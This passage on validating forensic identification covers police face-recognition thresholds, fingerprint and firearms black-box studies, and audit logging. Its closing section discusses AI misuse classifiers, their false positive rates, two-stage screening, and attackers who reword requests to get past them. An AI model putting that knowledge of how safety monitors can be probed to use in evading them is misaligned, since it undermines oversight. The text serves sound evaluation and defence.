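A laboratory can also handle its images more carefully than a busy police unit would. When the first results for 28 photographs looked anomalous, the testers checked the searches, marked the eyes by hand and, where needed, ran the searches again. In some cases the software had matched a small face in the background. Police operators can mark the eyes too, but they don't know the right answer and may not notice an error. These corrections matter because the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 represents only about eight searches.

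The 2022 street test of the NEC software was closer to a scenario evaluation, with volunteers walking past real police cameras. Operational results for the same system come from the Metropolitan Police, whose alerts in 2024–25 were correct in 2,067 of 2,077 cases, according to POST. That is an error rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 0.8%. If the force classified the alerts correctly, the sample is large enough to show that precision was high at the places where it deployed its cameras.

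Operational counts work for live cameras because an officer can check the identity of the person who set off the alert. In a search for a suspect, a wrong identification may never be discovered. PCAST cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The witness had assumed, without evidence, that every mistake had been discovered.

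### Testing the people as well as the software

The laboratory left human review out of its test, although British police rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Forensic scientists test such judgements with black-box studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. They are called black-box studies because the researchers record only the examiners' answers, not their reasoning.

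PCAST concluded that only black-box studies can establish the accuracy of a method that depends on human judgement. It asked for realistic samples, examiners who don't know the answers, a plan fixed in advance, organisers with no stake in the result, published data and more than one study. It found only two properly designed studies of crime-scene fingerprints. The table shows how often examiners wrongly matched prints from different people, excluding inconclusive answers.

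| Study | False matches | Rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33%, or 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4%, or 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4%, or 1 in 73 |

In the FBI study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs drawn from a set of 744. The researchers searched the FBI's database with each crime-scene print and picked the false candidates from the closest matches. The Miami-Dade study did not select its pairs that way, so its false candidates should have been easier to reject, yet its error rate was about 25 times higher. PCAST refused to drop the possible clerical errors, because nobody should remove mistakes from a validation study after seeing the results. Clerical errors, like misjudgements, can send innocent people to jail.

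Hicklin and colleagues followed up the FBI study with *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), using pairs from searches of the FBI's newer and larger system, which finds closer look-alikes. They gave 156 examiners 80 non-mated and 20 mated pairs each. Examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of the non-mated pairs, or about 0.3% of those on which they reached a conclusion, and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the mated pairs. The study found no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate of false matches.

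One examiner made most of the false matches, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second examiner checking blind would probably have caught each mistake. In the 2011 study, too, most examiners correctly excluded five of the six pairs that somebody had wrongly matched. The US Justice Department told PCAST that the error rates of two examiners could be multiplied. PCAST disagreed, because both examiners may struggle with the same difficult print, as those in the Mayfield case did.

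### What the fingerprint studies leave out

The 2025 study has the same weakness as the British face test. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to non-mated pairs, but only 151 different pairs, and all the crime-scene prints in the study came from 23 people. If one search in 100 returned a print similar enough to fool most examiners, a sample of 151 pairs would have a 22% chance of containing none. The study is therefore good evidence about examiners' ordinary lapses but weak evidence about rare, very close resemblances like the one between Mayfield's print and Daoud's.

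The examiners differ as much as the prints do. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. A few of them made most of the errors, so the researchers did not assume that everyone had the same error rate. They estimated the false match rate for bullets at 0.66%, but the 95% interval ran from 0.31% to 1.42%. A police unit with five reviewers may have no error-prone examiners or two, so it needs to test its own staff.

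Examiners who volunteer may also be better than the profession as a whole. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that the studies recruit unrepresentative examiners. In data from two studies, it finds that the examiners who made the most errors left more questions unanswered, so ignoring the missing answers could make error rates look far too low.

Inconclusive answers can have a similar effect. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticises a handwriting study that reported 114 errors in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive answers raises the rate to 3.6%. The study also counted a wrong judgement as an error only if the examiner was definite about it. In a police search, someone estimating how many strangers a reviewer will confirm should divide the errors by all the lists the reviewer sees, but a jury considering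 one confirmed match needs the rate among conclusive answers.

Examiners in these studies knew they were being tested and may have been more cautious than usual. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, add that a single research group produced much of the evidence and that fingerprint examiners have no standard method. So even a precise error rate doesn't describe a particular procedure that a laboratory could copy. Quigley-McBride and Blackall would like to see many smaller experiments on how each step of an examination affects accuracy.

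The Justice Department attacked PCAST's report from the other direction. Its *Statement on the PCAST Report* calls it a fundamental error to claim that only black-box studies of PCAST's design can establish error rates, and the department announced that it would not follow the report's recommendations. Other experiments can be informative, but any estimate of an error rate needs cases where the right answer is known, and ordinary casework rarely provides them.

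For face searches, police could collect such cases by adding test images to the normal queue without telling the reviewers. American airport security similarly tests its screeners by sending weapons through checkpoints in luggage. If one British search in 100 used a photograph of a volunteer who wasn't in the database, forces would collect about 250 tests a month. Just over a month without a reviewer wrongly matching a volunteer to someone in the database would show that reviewers confirmed a match in fewer than 1% of such searches, the level at which the worked example favoured checking every score between 0.80 and 0.90. The volunteers would all have to be different people, and the result would be an average over reviewers.

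### From the first test to daily use

An agency should decide what it can accept before it sees any results. It needs to write down how bad a false match is compared with a miss, the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR) it will allow at its real gallery size, including for the worst-affected group, and what officers may do with a match. If no threshold meets those limits, it should not switch the system on. British police chiefs settled on a threshold in 2024 only after seeing how many leads they lost at a higher one.

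The agency should then choose the threshold on one set of people and measure the error rates on another. Using the same set for both makes the error rates look lower than they are. For example, if a tester sets the threshold just above the highest of n scores between strangers, the test will show no false positives, however bad the software is. But the next score between strangers will exceed that threshold with a probability of 1/(n + 1), on average.

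In the laboratory's test of the Idemia algorithm that is to replace the Police National Database software, any threshold between 3051 and 3981 separated strangers from correct matches perfectly. If each of the 401 volunteers counts as one trial, a threshold just above 3051 would still produce a false positive for about one new person in 400 in searches of a gallery of 180,000. A threshold nearer 3981 should do better, but measuring how much better would take a second set of volunteers. That set should include poor images, since a threshold chosen on sharp ones can miss most of the right people in blurred ones.

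After the laboratory tests, the system should run for a while with nobody acting on its results. Rite Aid's staff began confronting customers without any such trial, according to the Federal Trade Commission. For database searches, the agency can run the new software alongside the old and compare the lists. For a street camera, it could load a watchlist of people who were in prison that day, so that every alert would be false. If 100,000 faces passed without an alert, FPIR for that list would be below about 0.003%, though this limit would be somewhat higher if many people passed the camera twice. The camera would still scan passers-by who had not agreed to a test, so the test would need a legal basis too.

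From the first silent run, the agency should log every search, including those that return no candidates. The log should include the probe, the gallery size, the software version, the threshold, the candidates with their scores, and the reviewer's decision. Detroit's detectives had neither the scores nor the other candidates when they pursued Robert Williams. Counting searches would also make it possible to calculate the rate of known wrongful arrests per search.

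Once officers act on matches, the agency should count errors by taking a random sample of searches and later establishing who each person was from evidence other than the face. The sample must include searches that returned nobody, because those contain the misses. Neither side cited such a count in the 2024 British dispute over lost leads. Complaints and lawsuits can't replace this count because they reveal only the mistakes that somebody managed to prove.

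Some changes make the old results invalid:

- A new version of the software can put scores on a different scale. The Home Office upgraded face search on the Police National Database in 2021 but commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's tests only in the winter of 2023. Those tests should have come before the upgrade.
- A larger gallery raises FPIR at a fixed threshold unless the software adjusts its scores.
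- A new camera or source of images changes the scores of correct matches as well as those of strangers.
- A new use changes the costs. A threshold suited to leads that a detective will investigate is too low if officers start making arrests on the strength of a match.

The agency can repeat a standard set of searches with little effort after each change, but it should replace the images from time to time, because a vendor that sees the same test often enough can tune its software to pass.

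### Classifiers that look for misuse of AI

AI companies face a similar problem when they screen conversations for rare and dangerous requests, such as help making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, which raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system.

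Even at the lower false positive rate, most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, ten of them are dangerous, and the classifier catches nine. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also stops about 5,000 harmless conversations, so about one flagged conversation in 560 is dangerous. At 0.38%, about one in 4,200 is. A refusal usually harms a user much less than an arrest harms a suspect, so a company can reasonably accept a ratio that would be intolerable for the police.

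The newer system also resembles a search with two thresholds. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm only uses some extra computing. But both classifiers process the same conversation, so a harmless question about viruses that misleads the first may also mislead the second, just as a look-alike can fool both the software and the reviewer.

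False positives are easier to measure here than in policing, because a company has millions of real conversations and can run a new classifier on all of them before it blocks anything. Conversations by the same user or on the same subject are not independent, so a sample needs to cover many users. The company also has to check by hand whether the flagged conversations were harmless.

Misses are much harder to measure. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but people who want dangerous help will keep changing their wording until something works. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 system, which is useful evidence about how much effort an attack takes. That evidence can't be converted into a miss rate, because the testers are not a random sample of future attackers.

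A company needs far more evidence if it wants to close accounts or report users to the police. To be confident of making no more than one wrongful report a day among 10 million daily conversations, it would need to test the classifier on about 30 million conversations known to be harmless and get no false alarms. No company could confirm by hand that so many conversations are harmless, so a person should examine each case before a report goes out.
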